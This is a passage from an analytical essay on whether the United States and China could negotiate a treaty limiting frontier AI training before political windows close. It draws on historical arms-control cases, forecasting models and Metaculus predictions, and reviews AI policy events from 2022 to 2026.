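This weakens Guest's reason for shortening his estimate. Rising alarm may make leaders hurry, but it may also lead them to discard what their officials have already agreed. But the EU eventually passed the act, so a change of priorities can delay an agreement without preventing it.

### Changes that are hard to reverse

Political windows can reopen, as the revival of US-China talks in 2026 suggests, but some technical changes are effectively permanent. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), classifies the obstacles to restraint by how easily governments could reverse them. It lists the influence of AI companies and a refusal to accept inspections as reversible, the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI as difficult to undo, and more efficient algorithms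 and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo.

Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Whether a four-year negotiation is worth starting could depend on where in that range the true rate lies. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train when the talks begin. At the slow rate, it would take about 1,200 chips four years later, and inspectors might still find them. At the fast rate, it would take 28 chips after two years and a single chip before the end of the third. Few people would expect the fast rate to continue for that long, but even a tenfold fall each year would leave the requirement at ten chips after four years.

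Creating a dangerous model would be a more abrupt change. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett says that proving a developer has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem. A treaty signed just after someone had trained such a model would therefore have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would be much harder than controlling training alone.

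Nobody can say in advance when these changes will reach a point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what a model will be able to do until its developers train it. Barnett therefore recommends that governments act early by taking smaller steps, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated. These steps would preserve the option of halting AI development without requiring a halt now. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* similarly argues for early rules, on the grounds that only a handful of American companies do most of the country's frontier training and that this will not last long.

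### The Bristol forecast and current timelines

A 2023 follow-up report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to estimate whether there would be enough time. It gave a 44% chance that American policy elites had already had a risk awareness moment. For Chinese elites, it gave 54% in one place and 57% in another. It also gave a 60% chance that the moment would come by 2026 if it had not come already. For the United States, the 44% and 60% figures together imply a chance of about 78% by 2026 (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.6).

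The report initially expected an agreement within one or two years of a risk awareness moment, but adopted Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the question in more depth. Working inspections might take another six to 12 months. The report concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of having CHARTS in place before it stopped being relevant. That forecast relied on a review of predictions about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The median date in the review was 2045, and the report expressed doubt that transformative AI would come soon.

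Three years later, elites in neither country seem alarmed enough to consider extreme measures. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Xi had warned in June of a "loss of control" of the technology, but his government rejected calls to slow development, which it saw as an American attempt to stay ahead. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that American leaders do think AI is risky but worry most about competition when they deal with China.

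The time available also looks much shorter than it did in 2023. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* reports that in the second half of 2025, users of the forecasting website expected that, by April 2028, AI systems would be able to write programs that can program AI. A negotiation that began in December 2026 would end more than two and a half years after that date if it took four years, and eight months after it even if it took only two, the fast end of Guest's interval.

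AI that can program AI would not necessarily be a point of no return. But *The Closing Window* warns that AI systems able to do AI research would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective, and could speed up algorithmic progress without any large training run. The Bristol report's 40% now looks too high unless governments can negotiate much faster than Guest expected.

### The race between negotiating and closing

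A simple model shows how much speed matters. Suppose windows last m years on average and close at a constant rate, just as they open at one in the arrival-rate model. Their lengths then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a window is still open after T years of negotiation is:

P(still open) = exp(−T/m)

If m is two years and every negotiation takes exactly four, the chance of signing before the window closes is exp(−2), or 13.5%. But Guest imagined a roughly lognormal distribution of durations, in which a negotiation is as likely to take half the central estimate as double it. The chance is 37% for a negotiation that takes two years and 2% for one that takes eight. Halving the duration therefore raises the chance by more than doubling it lowers it, so averaging over the whole distribution raises the result to about 16%.

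The table gives the chance of finishing in time for other values. In each column, the durations keep the same proportional spread as Guest's.

| Average life of a window | Talks typically take 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 16% | 37% |
| 2 years | 16% | 37% | 59% |
| 4 years | 37% | 59% | 77% |

Halving the negotiating time in the central case would raise the chance from 16% to 37%. Doubling the time the window stays open would have the same effect, because the chance depends only on the ratio of negotiating time to window length. These figures assume that serious talks take place. Using Guest's figure of 40% for the chance of such talks after risk awareness moments and a hard push, the chance of a signed agreement is about 6% if talks typically take four years and 15% if they take two.

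The two-year average is only an illustration. The opening for détente lasted about three years and the one under Gorbachev about six, but people remember those openings partly because they lasted long enough to produce treaties. The result also depends on how window lengths are distributed. If every window lasted exactly two years, only 5% of talks would finish in time at Guest's pace, but 50% would if talks took half as long.

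A technical deadline would shorten the time further. If a point of no return were four years away on average, and as unpredictable as the closing of a window, the combined rate would be 0.75 a year (0.5 for the window plus 0.25 for the point of no return). The chance that Guest's talks finish before either happens would fall from 16% to about 7%.

The model also shows why it matters that Guest's data leave out failed talks. His distribution has a mean of about 4.4 years. If windows lasted two years on average, the talks that finished in time would have taken an average of 3.2 years, because most of the slow ones would have failed. A historian who looked only at signed treaties would therefore underestimate the length of negotiations by more than a year. If the talks behind Guest's reference classes faced similar pressure, his estimate of four years is too low.

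In the model, talks end when the window closes, which makes it too pessimistic, because negotiations sometimes survive a loss of interest or a change of leader. The United States and the Soviet Union began the START talks in 1982, broke them off in 1983, resumed them in 1985 and signed a treaty in 1991, by which time both countries had changed leaders. But that process took nine years, and few people working on AI would want to count on having that long.

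### Quick agreements and slow ones

The quickest agreements have often demanded little. The nuclear accident conventions that followed Chernobyl took five months, but they covered only notification and assistance. Even without a formal agreement to negotiate, Biden and Xi took a year after their Woodside summit to issue a statement on nuclear weapons.

Before the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said of a deal on AI, "This is like a one-page document," according to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. One page might be enough to announce a pause in training, but it could hardly explain how each side would check that the other had stopped. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, doubted the summit would produce more than a statement of principles, and thought concrete joint steps might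 need "some accident or crisis".

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, also expect a deal to follow a disaster. Jeremie told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expected Trump to meet Xi directly after an AI incident that killed many people. Skipping the Senate would save time, but he conceded that the United States does not yet have the technology to confidently verify that China has stopped. The two leaders might therefore sign quickly and soon suspect each other of cheating. Metaculus forecasters were more pessimistic in 2025, giving a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient even if AI killed more than a million people.

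The Washington Naval Treaty is an encouraging exception, because it was both quick and demanding. Delegates met in November 1921, signed in February 1922 and agreed to scrap existing battleships. Leicht points out that the naval race had continued for years after the First World War, and that the treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. Battleships were also hard to hide, an advantage that negotiators of an AI agreement would not have.

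Verification is likely to be the slowest part of an AI negotiation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, and argues that solving one verification problem could make another worse. More thorough inspections would reveal more valuable information, but limiting what inspectors could see would leave more uncertainty, which domestic opponents could use to demand further checks. Each round of demands would prolong the talks, and the window could close before they ended.

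Neither government is well organised for such talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that several American agencies are competing to lead a voluntary process for evaluating advanced AI, while in China responsibility is spread across ministries, security services and technical networks. Neither side has a body that can both judge the risks of a frontier model and speak for its government. Even agreeing what to discuss can take months. Center told WVIA that after Biden and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue, several months passed before their delegations first met to try to frame an agenda.

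Governments could do some of this work before a window opens. They could choose their negotiators, test inspection methods, and start from an existing draft such as MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In the model, preparation that cut the talks from four years to two would more than double the chance of finishing in time, even if it did not make the window last longer.

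### What forecasters expect

Metaculus has two groups of questions about a treaty between the United States and China that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether both countries will have signed one by various years, and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks whether both will be parties to one.

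| Question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| Signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Party to a treaty | August–October 2025 | 16% | 25% |
| Signed a treaty | August–October 2025 | 26% | 40% |

The law explains part of the gap. A country that signs a treaty usually becomes a party only after ratifying it, and ratification in the United States requires the Senate's consent. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it.

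In the latest figures, the chance of being a party is about 62% of the chance of having signed, for both 2030 and 2035. If the gap came only from the time ratification takes, it should be smaller for 2035, because a treaty signed in 2029 could easily be in force by then. Forecasters may have expected some treaties never to be ratified. The gap could also come from the small samples, since the latest figures are based on 26 forecasters for the first question and 22 for the second.

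A treaty that only monitored AI development would count as a yes on either question, so the forecasts overstate the chance of a treaty like CHARTS. A narrower question is whether the two countries will agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. By June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance at 9%.

That is low, but still higher than Guest's estimates imply. By those estimates, even if both countries had had risk awareness moments in June 2026 and campaigners had begun a hard push, there would have been a 40% chance of serious talks. If the talks happened, they would have had only about a 13% chance of finishing within two and a half years, which makes the overall chance about 5%. The forecasters must therefore have expected a faster process than Guest did, or thought that a much less demanding agreement would count.

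## Whether leaders and campaigners can open a window

A forecast such as Metaculus's 9% already accounts for what politicians, officials and campaigners are likely to do. Anyone hoping to improve on it needs to know how much these people can affect the outcome. Histories of arms control often credit a president or a movement with opening a window, but that can mean several things, and evidence that someone did one of them can be weak evidence that they did another.

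### Four kinds of influence

People can open a window that would otherwise have stayed closed, make one open sooner, widen one, or use one that opened anyway. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask what would have happened if those people had not acted.

| Influence | What would have happened without it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | No window in the period that matters | A new president makes limits on training a personal cause, and the rival government responds |
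| Bringing forward | The same window, but later | Protests push two governments into talks a year before they had planned to start |
| Widening | A shorter window, or one that allowed only a weaker agreement | Scientists find a way to check a training run without seeing the model |
| Using | The same window, but with less chance of an agreement | After an accident, an official hands both leaders a finished draft |

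Bringing a window forward matters most when there is a deadline. Suppose a point of no return could come at any time and is four years away on average. A window due in three years then has a 47% chance of opening before that point, and bringing it forward by a year raises the chance to 61%.

U, the difference a push makes, measures how well a group can use a window. A group can have a high U without having helped to open the window.

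Influence also depends on the actor's position. A head of government can decide to start talks, but only for one side. Officials control the drafts, the timetable and much of the advice that reaches the leader. Scientists can explain a danger or show how to verify a limit. Campaigners control none of this and have to work through people who do. If they persuade a president to propose talks a year earlier than the president otherwise would have, they have brought a window forward, even if it was the president's proposal that opened it.

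### Can anyone make a moment ripe?

Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs mostly wait for a window to open, but they can also create one by persuading people that an existing situation is a crisis. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues give the example of the large number of migrants at the US border with Mexico, which some people in the debate call a crisis. If others accept that label, the issue can rise up the agenda even though the facts haven't changed.

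Their other examples are closer to using a window than opening one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush and Dick Cheney argued that Saddam Hussein had ties to al-Qaeda, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Bush and Cheney had not caused the opening, but they largely decided how it was used. People who want an AI agreement could lose a window in the same way to somebody with a different solution.

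Researchers often credit entrepreneurs with whatever change other causes fail to explain, according to Petridou and colleagues. But an energetic person can be found near almost any new policy, so their presence is weak evidence that they caused it.

Zartman's theory leaves more room for creating opportunities, because it makes ripeness depend on what the two sides perceive. Outsiders can "ripen" a conflict, in Zartman's term, by convincing both sides that the present is painful and that something better is available. If a stalemate already exists but the leaders ignore it, a mediator can draw attention to it. The American diplomat Chester Crocker did this in the 1980s while mediating the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and South African troops from Namibia. If there is no stalemate, a powerful mediator can try to create one, as NATO did by bombing Serb positions in Bosnia in 1995.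 A powerful mediator can also offer rewards, as the United States did with aid during the talks between Egypt and Israel over Sinai.

When none of this is possible, Zartman recommends positioning, which means staying in contact with both sides, suggesting ideas and settling basic principles while waiting. Positioning helps a mediator use a window but doesn't open one.

Zartman himself objects that if pain makes leaders negotiate, ripening a conflict may mean making it worse, which he compares to brinkmanship. For AI, this would mean making the race more dangerous in the hope of ending it. He also warns that pain can harden resistance. During the hostage crisis of 1979–81, the US government expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Iran's leaders took it as proof that they were right to hold out. Chinese leaders might react to tighter chip controls the same way.

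Because the theory doesn't predict when a moment will become ripe, it is also hard to test whether a mediator made it ripe. If persuasion works, one can say that it ripened the moment, and if it fails, that the moment wasn't ready. No outsider could force a stalemate on the United States and China the way NATO did on the sides in Bosnia, so a mediator would have to rely on persuasion. Zartman hoped that an attractive offer could sometimes bring parties to negotiate without a painful stalemate, but found few examples.

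The political scientist Emanuel Adler described a different route in 1992. He studied an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and what to do about it. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American strategists and scientists developed the idea that two enemies could both be safer if they limited the weapons that made a surprise attack tempting. Some of these experts advised or joined the Kennedy administration. Others explained the idea to Soviet scientists, including at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings between scientists from both blocs. Adler linked these discussions to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.

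In Kingdon's theory, these experts would have been preparing a solution in the policy stream, which can't open a window. Adler made a stronger claim, that the experts' ideas changed what the two governments wanted. But governments choose which experts to listen to, and both sides had other reasons to limit missile defences, which were expensive and unreliable. Without the experts, the two governments might still have wanted to negotiate by 1969, but with a much poorer idea of what to ask for. The case is therefore clearer evidence that experts can widen a window than that they can open one.

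An earlier group of scientists campaigned in the 1940s for civilian control of atomic energy, and the University of Notre Dame (2025) counts their campaign among the protests that led to progress on nuclear arms. They got civilian control in the United States. Many of them also wanted international control, but the Baruch Plan, which proposed it, failed.

### Borah, Hughes and the naval race

Leicht attributes the Washington Naval Treaty to a shift in governments' incentives. Other accounts give much of the credit to William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho. In December 1920 Borah proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan halve their naval construction for five years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920). His resolution passed in May 1921 with overwhelming support from the press and the public, according to EBSCO.

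The new president, Warren Harding, had called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine" in the month of Borah's proposal, and he still supported the building programme during his first hundred days in office. The naval historian John Maurer concludes in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that the vote in Congress "forced Harding's hand". In the U.S. Navy's account, Harding showed more initiative and saw political capital in a popular cause. Raza (2022), in *Reporting the Battle for Peace*, includes outflanking Borah among Harding's motives, which suggests that he took up the cause partly because Borah had made it popular.

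Leicht's explanation fits Britain and Japan better than the United States. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921. Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, and the navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, said he was at his wit's end. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994) calls the three countries' shared wish to save money a principal reason for the conference. The United States could have afforded the naval race, though, and Harding still felt strongly about finishing six battlecruisers. But building them had become politically harder in Washington, partly because of Borah's campaign, which therefore helped cause the shift in incentives that Leicht describes.

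There might still have been a conference without Borah. Lord Lee, the head of the British Admiralty, hinted to Washington that time was short, because Britain's alliance with Japan was due for renewal and disarmament would be harder afterwards. In Japan, the politician Ozaki Yukio was campaigning for talks in the press and in parliament. But Woodrow Wilson had refused to consider a conference in 1919 and 1920, so war-weariness and debt had not been enough alone. The National Interest's *The Boldness of Charles Evans Hughes* reports that Harding had first favoured building up the navy to gain an edge before any conference. The window probably opened earlier because of Borah, before more ships had been built. If renewing the alliance would have ruled out a deal, it may not have opened at all without him.

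Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, then widened the window. A less ambitious secretary could have used the conference just to issue a statement, and few people in Washington expected a treaty. Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, thought Britain and Japan would reject an American offer and be blamed for the failure. Hughes prepared a detailed plan in secret with a few advisers. On the first day of the conference, he named the ships that each country should stop building or scrap. When Japan asked for 70% of American strength in large warships, Hughes held it to 60%. In return he agreed not to strengthen American bases in the western Pacific, which he thought Congress would refuse to pay for anyway.

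Public opinion also limited what the delegates could do. Raza cites the diary of Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, who wrote that a British proposal to change the tonnage ratios was rejected out of concern about the public. Britain tried to get submarines abolished by appealing directly to Americans, but the five naval powers could not agree even to limit the number of submarines.

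In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to extend the limits to other ships. American peace societies were thriving and all three governments still wanted to save money, yet the talks failed. Popular support and tight budgets evidently don't guarantee an agreement, even between governments that have reached one before. Fanning argues that the failure helped prepare the treaty the three countries signed in London in 1930, so a failed attempt may still improve the chances of a later one.

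### Kennedy's gesture and Gorbachev's

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union at American University. He announced talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days and completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in about six weeks. Russia Matters reports that over the following months each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe.

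The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment". The idea was for one side to make a small, easily reversible concession, wait for the other to match it, and then offer a larger one. The Belfer Center judges that it worked, and that such exchanges could in principle replace an arms race with a race to reduce tension.

The Cuban missile crisis had taken place only eight months before Kennedy's speech, which is a serious flaw in the episode as an experiment. A master's thesis by Hald-Mortensen attributes Kennedy's interest in cooperation to the crisis. The New York Review of Books placed the treaty in the upswing that followed the crisis, and The Option Space describes the hotline and the test ban as the first responses to it. Time reported in 1963 that Kennedy saw the Cold War as a stalemate and had been thinking about such a speech for several months. This fits Zartman's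 theory, in which a narrowly avoided catastrophe makes leaders look for a way out. If the crisis moved both leaders, it could have produced the speech and the treaty without the speech causing the treaty.

The order of events is another reason for caution. Kennedy used the speech to announce the Moscow talks, so the governments must have agreed to hold them before he spoke. Goodby shows that both sides already considered a test ban important but could not agree on underground tests. The treaty avoided that disagreement by allowing underground tests.

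Talks would probably have taken place without the speech, and might have led to the same treaty. But the speech may have made the treaty easier to accept. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, praised the speech warmly to the American negotiator Averell Harriman the day after the two sides initialled the text. The speech is more likely to have influenced the later cuts, which neither government had negotiated in detail. If so, Kennedy widened a window that the crisis had opened, though he could not keep it open for long. The exchange of gestures slowed that autumn. Etzioni attributed this to West German objections, expectations that had risen too high and the approaching election year.

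Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar gesture when no recent crisis had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In August 1985, five months after coming to power, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed tests in February 1987. A leader can evidently make a clear and prolonged offer that involves sacrifice and still get no matching response. Kennedy had offered in 1963 to give up tests that both governments were ready to stop, but Reagan's officials wanted to test new weapons and doubted that they could verify a ban.

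Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) gives the halt more credit. It counts the halt among the steps by which Soviet leaders showed they were serious, and says the negotiations of those years helped create the conditions for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. But governments did not conclude that treaty until 1996, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the halt deserves little of the credit for it.

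Gorbachev achieved far more with concessions on missiles, and his case is the best evidence that one head of government can open a window. Zartman cites Stephen Stedman's research on Rhodesia, which found that a new leader may see a painful stalemate where a predecessor in the same circumstances did not. Before 1985, the Soviet economy was already struggling and Soviet troops were stuck in Afghanistan, but Gorbachev's predecessors had not offered comparable concessions. Another leader might have held out for years. Economic decline might eventually have forced one to negotiate, in which case Gorbachev made the window open sooner. He also needed a partner in Washington, and the American peace movement may have helped him get one.

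### Did the freeze movement change Reagan's mind?

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Within two years the idea had become a mass movement, and nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That autumn, ten states held referendums on such a freeze and nine approved it. Support averaged 72% in polls in 1983. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the movement, together with similar protests in Europe, pushed Reagan into the arms agreements of the late 1980s.

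The White House almost certainly took the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the administration saw it as a possible threat to its weapons programme and to its chances in the 1984 election. He led a group from several departments that planned how to oppose it. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites memos from Reagan's presidential library in which officials discussed how to defeat the movement or take over its language. One aide argued that the administration would win over few freeze supporters unless it used the word "freeze" itself.

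These records show that officials were worried, but not that they changed course. There is good evidence that pressure for a freeze changed Reagan's rhetoric. In April 1982, the month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he began to say in public that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Gorbachev took office only three years later, so Reagan can't have been responding to him.

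Protest probably also made talks start earlier. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, written during the debate, said that public pressure could push the administration into talks on strategic weapons much sooner than it wanted, and that protests in Europe had already forced an early start to separate talks with Moscow. In a 1998 book on protest and American arms control, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued that movements can push a government towards negotiations by making an issue matter at elections, by strengthening sympathetic politicians, and by supplying ideas that officials can use.

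An example of the third is the "zero option", Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own medium-range missiles. History News Network reports that on the evening of the offer Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the government had got the idea from the protesters' banners. The administration adopted it to weaken the protests, and most observers thought it was meant to stall negotiations, because Moscow seemed certain to refuse. Six years later, Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that abolished those missiles. The protesters had helped circulate a proposal that neither government took seriously until a window opened.

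The case that the movement caused the window is weaker. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution, the two governments never negotiated a freeze, and Reagan easily won re-election in 1984 against an opponent whose party supported a freeze. Media coverage fell sharply after 1983, and the movement was in decline by the time Gorbachev came to power. Maar argues that politicians had taken up the idea and diluted it, and that Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile defence system had slowed the movement.

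Wittner argues that the movement also influenced Gorbachev, who met its leaders, followed some of their advice and said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. That may be true, but Gorbachev also had a political reason to praise activists who were putting pressure on Reagan. Other historians, including Paul Lettow, describe Reagan as a sincere opponent of nuclear weapons who needed no pushing. In autumn 1983, with protests spreading, Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Protest may have given him a reason to act on a wish he already had, which would partly reconcile the two views.

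Specialists tend to accept that activism had some influence on policy but disagree about how much. At a Wilson Center event, the historian David Patterson and the retired arms negotiator Stan Riveles broadly accepted Wittner's argument but disagreed with him on important points. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of Maar's later book, agrees that activism influenced policy, though the reviewer had argued the same thing in earlier work. Without the movement, Gorbachev would probably still have come to power and offered concessions. But Reagan might have started talks later, and might not have proposed the zero option for Gorbachev to accept.

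### A treaty without the great powers

The campaign against landmines is a stronger example of outsiders causing an opening. In 1992 six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They presented mines as a humanitarian problem, because the victims were often farmers and children, sometimes years after a war had ended. Reed recommends the same change of emphasis for nuclear weapons, from national security to the harm they do to people.

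In May 1996, a United Nations forum that worked by consensus agreed only to tighten restrictions on the use of landmines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 of them did.

No single disaster explains the timing. Without the campaign, most governments would probably have kept to the restrictions of 1996. The campaigners also needed Axworthy, because without him no government would have been willing to set a deadline and leave the consensus forum. Together they seem to have opened a window by going ahead without the countries that would have blocked a ban. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

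This was a reasonable bargain for landmines, since a ban could protect civilians in the countries that accepted it. A limit on AI training would do much less good on the same terms. If 122 governments signed CHARTS without the United States and China, the race between the two would continue. The treaty might still put moral pressure on them, but it would open a window between them only if one or both responded.

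### How much influence each actor has

The table gives the strongest case for each kind of actor. None of the evidence is as good as a controlled comparison would be.

| Actor | Strongest case | What it supports | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | Gorbachev's concessions on missiles | Causing a window | Economic decline might have forced another leader to make them later |
| Officials | Hughes's plan of 1921 | Widening a window | Britain and Japan already wanted relief from the cost |
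| Scientists | The arms control experts Adler studied | Widening a window, by giving both sides something to negotiate | Governments chose which experts to listen to |
| Campaigners, with great powers involved | The nuclear freeze and the European protests | Bringing talks forward | Reagan may have wanted an agreement anyway |
| Campaigners, without great powers | The landmine ban | Causing a window, with help from a government | The main military powers stayed out |

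Borah doesn't fit neatly into any row, because he was a politician with a vote but worked much as a campaigner does, by making it politically damaging for the president to refuse. His success suggests that campaigners do best when they have an ally with formal power, as the landmine campaigners had in Axworthy.

Influence usually weakens with each step between the actor and the decision. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of persuading one government to propose a serious limit, and the rival government has a 30% chance of responding to a proposal. The campaign then has a 6% chance of producing talks, while the head of the first government, who can propose the limit directly, has a 30% chance. Campaigners who could work in both countries might make the rival more likely to respond. But the nuclear freeze movement had no real counterpart that could put pressure on the Soviet government from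 within, and an American campaign on AI would face the same problem in China.

### Why famous successes mislead

The cases in the table are well known largely because a treaty followed each one, though the freeze campaigners had to wait until 1987. The University of Notre Dame writes that progress on nuclear arms has "usually been the result of social protest", and names campaigns from the 1940s, the years around 1960 and the 1980s. To show that protest caused the progress, one would also need to know how often protest failed to bring progress and how often progress came without protest.

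Suppose campaigners were active in 60 of the past 80 years, and windows opened once every 20 years on average whether or not anyone campaigned. We would expect three windows in the active years and one in the quiet years. A historian who studied only those four windows would find a campaign before three of them and might conclude that campaigning worked, even though windows opened at the same rate without it.

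Comparing the two rates would correct this mistake but would not show that the protest caused the talks, because the same danger can produce both. Reagan's arms build-up and his officials' talk of winning a nuclear war helped the freeze movement to grow. They could also have alarmed allies, members of Congress and Soviet leaders enough to encourage negotiations without any marches. Campaigns also tend to grow when success looks possible, since people are more willing to give time to a cause that seems to be winning.

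Claims of credit can also overlap. Borah, Hughes, Lord Lee, Ozaki and the press all have some claim to credit for the Washington treaty. If all of them were necessary, removing any one would have prevented the treaty, but it would be wrong to expect any one of them to succeed alone next time. This mistake is common in studies of foreign policy, and Haacke suggests that windows may be harder to exploit than the usual examples of successful entrepreneurs imply.

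Some errors instead understate the influence of leaders and campaigners. Politicians rarely admit that protesters changed their minds, and the Reagan administration denied at the time that it was running a campaign against the freeze referendums. A failed effort, like the Geneva conference of 1927, can also make a later one easier without getting credit.

A fairer study would start with attempts to open a window, including forgotten ones, and trace the outcome of each. It would record what informed observers expected before each attempt, so that a change in their forecasts could count as evidence even if no treaty followed. Nobody seems to have done this for arms control. It is still possible for AI, because forecasters were publishing estimates during the open letters and lobbying of recent years.

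## Two candidate windows for AI, 2022 to 2026

Two periods since 2022 look like windows for an international AI agreement. The first began with ChatGPT and had closed by the Paris summit of February 2025. The second began in spring 2026 and may still be open. Heads of government discussed the dangers of AI in both periods but did not limit any training runs. Nobody seems to have recorded forecasts of an agreement with and without a push, so anyone estimating U, the difference a push makes, has to work from what governments offered, signed and refused.

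### From ChatGPT to Paris

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory stopped. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, perhaps because it contained no specific demands.

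Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Biden and Xi met at Woodside two weeks later, and Fudan University traces the official US-China dialogue on AI to that meeting.

The year 2023 nearly qualifies as an exceptional window by Guest's test, which is whether leaders seriously express interest. A British prime minister had made AI safety a personal cause, and the American and Chinese presidents had discussed it. Few people would have predicted either before ChatGPT. But governments did not negotiate a limit on training at any of these meetings, so leaders' interest is a poor guide to whether an agreement like CHARTS is achievable.

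Leicht (2024) concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the window had been too small for what people were trying to achieve with it. The EU had passed its AI Act, but the act was unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI. Biden's executive order was in danger. In California, SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, had failed and left an organised opposition. Britain was the exception, since a Labour government had mostly kept its Conservative predecessor's commitments.

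Leicht doubted that two years of advocacy had made comprehensive safety legislation much more likely by 2028, which amounts to estimating that U for such legislation was close to zero. He thought much better of the AI safety institutes that several governments had founded, because they built expertise and met little resistance. By his account, the period was a window for creating institutions but hardly for passing binding rules.

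He gave two main reasons for the disappointment. First, advocates wanted to regulate dangers that had not yet appeared, so companies would have paid immediately for benefits that were years away. To make such rules seem urgent, some advocates had stressed that AI could help people design pathogens, and they lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. Second, advocates acquired awkward allies. In Europe they ended up defending the whole AI Act alongside groups that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, which made it easier to portray the bill as an attempt to protect jobs.

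If Leicht is right, the push may have lowered the chance of success in a later window, a harm that U for the first window does not include. He admits that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because waiting for more tangible risks would then mean waiting too long. He also wrote mainly about American and European law and set aside developments east and south of Europe, so his account is of little help in judging what China would have accepted.

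Donald Trump won the American election in November 2024 and revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office. Three weeks later France hosted the next major summit in Paris, named it the AI Action Summit, and put much more emphasis on investment. China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

The election probably made the window close faster and more completely, particularly in the United States, without being the only cause. Fear of falling behind had spread well beyond Washington. Leicht was already describing the French government as an opponent of safety efforts before Trump took office, and the British government that refused to sign in Paris was the Labour one he had praised.

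### What happened in 2026

Campaigners kept asking for an agreement after Paris. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a joint appeal by scientists and politicians, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. A month later a statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe. Neither led directly to negotiations.

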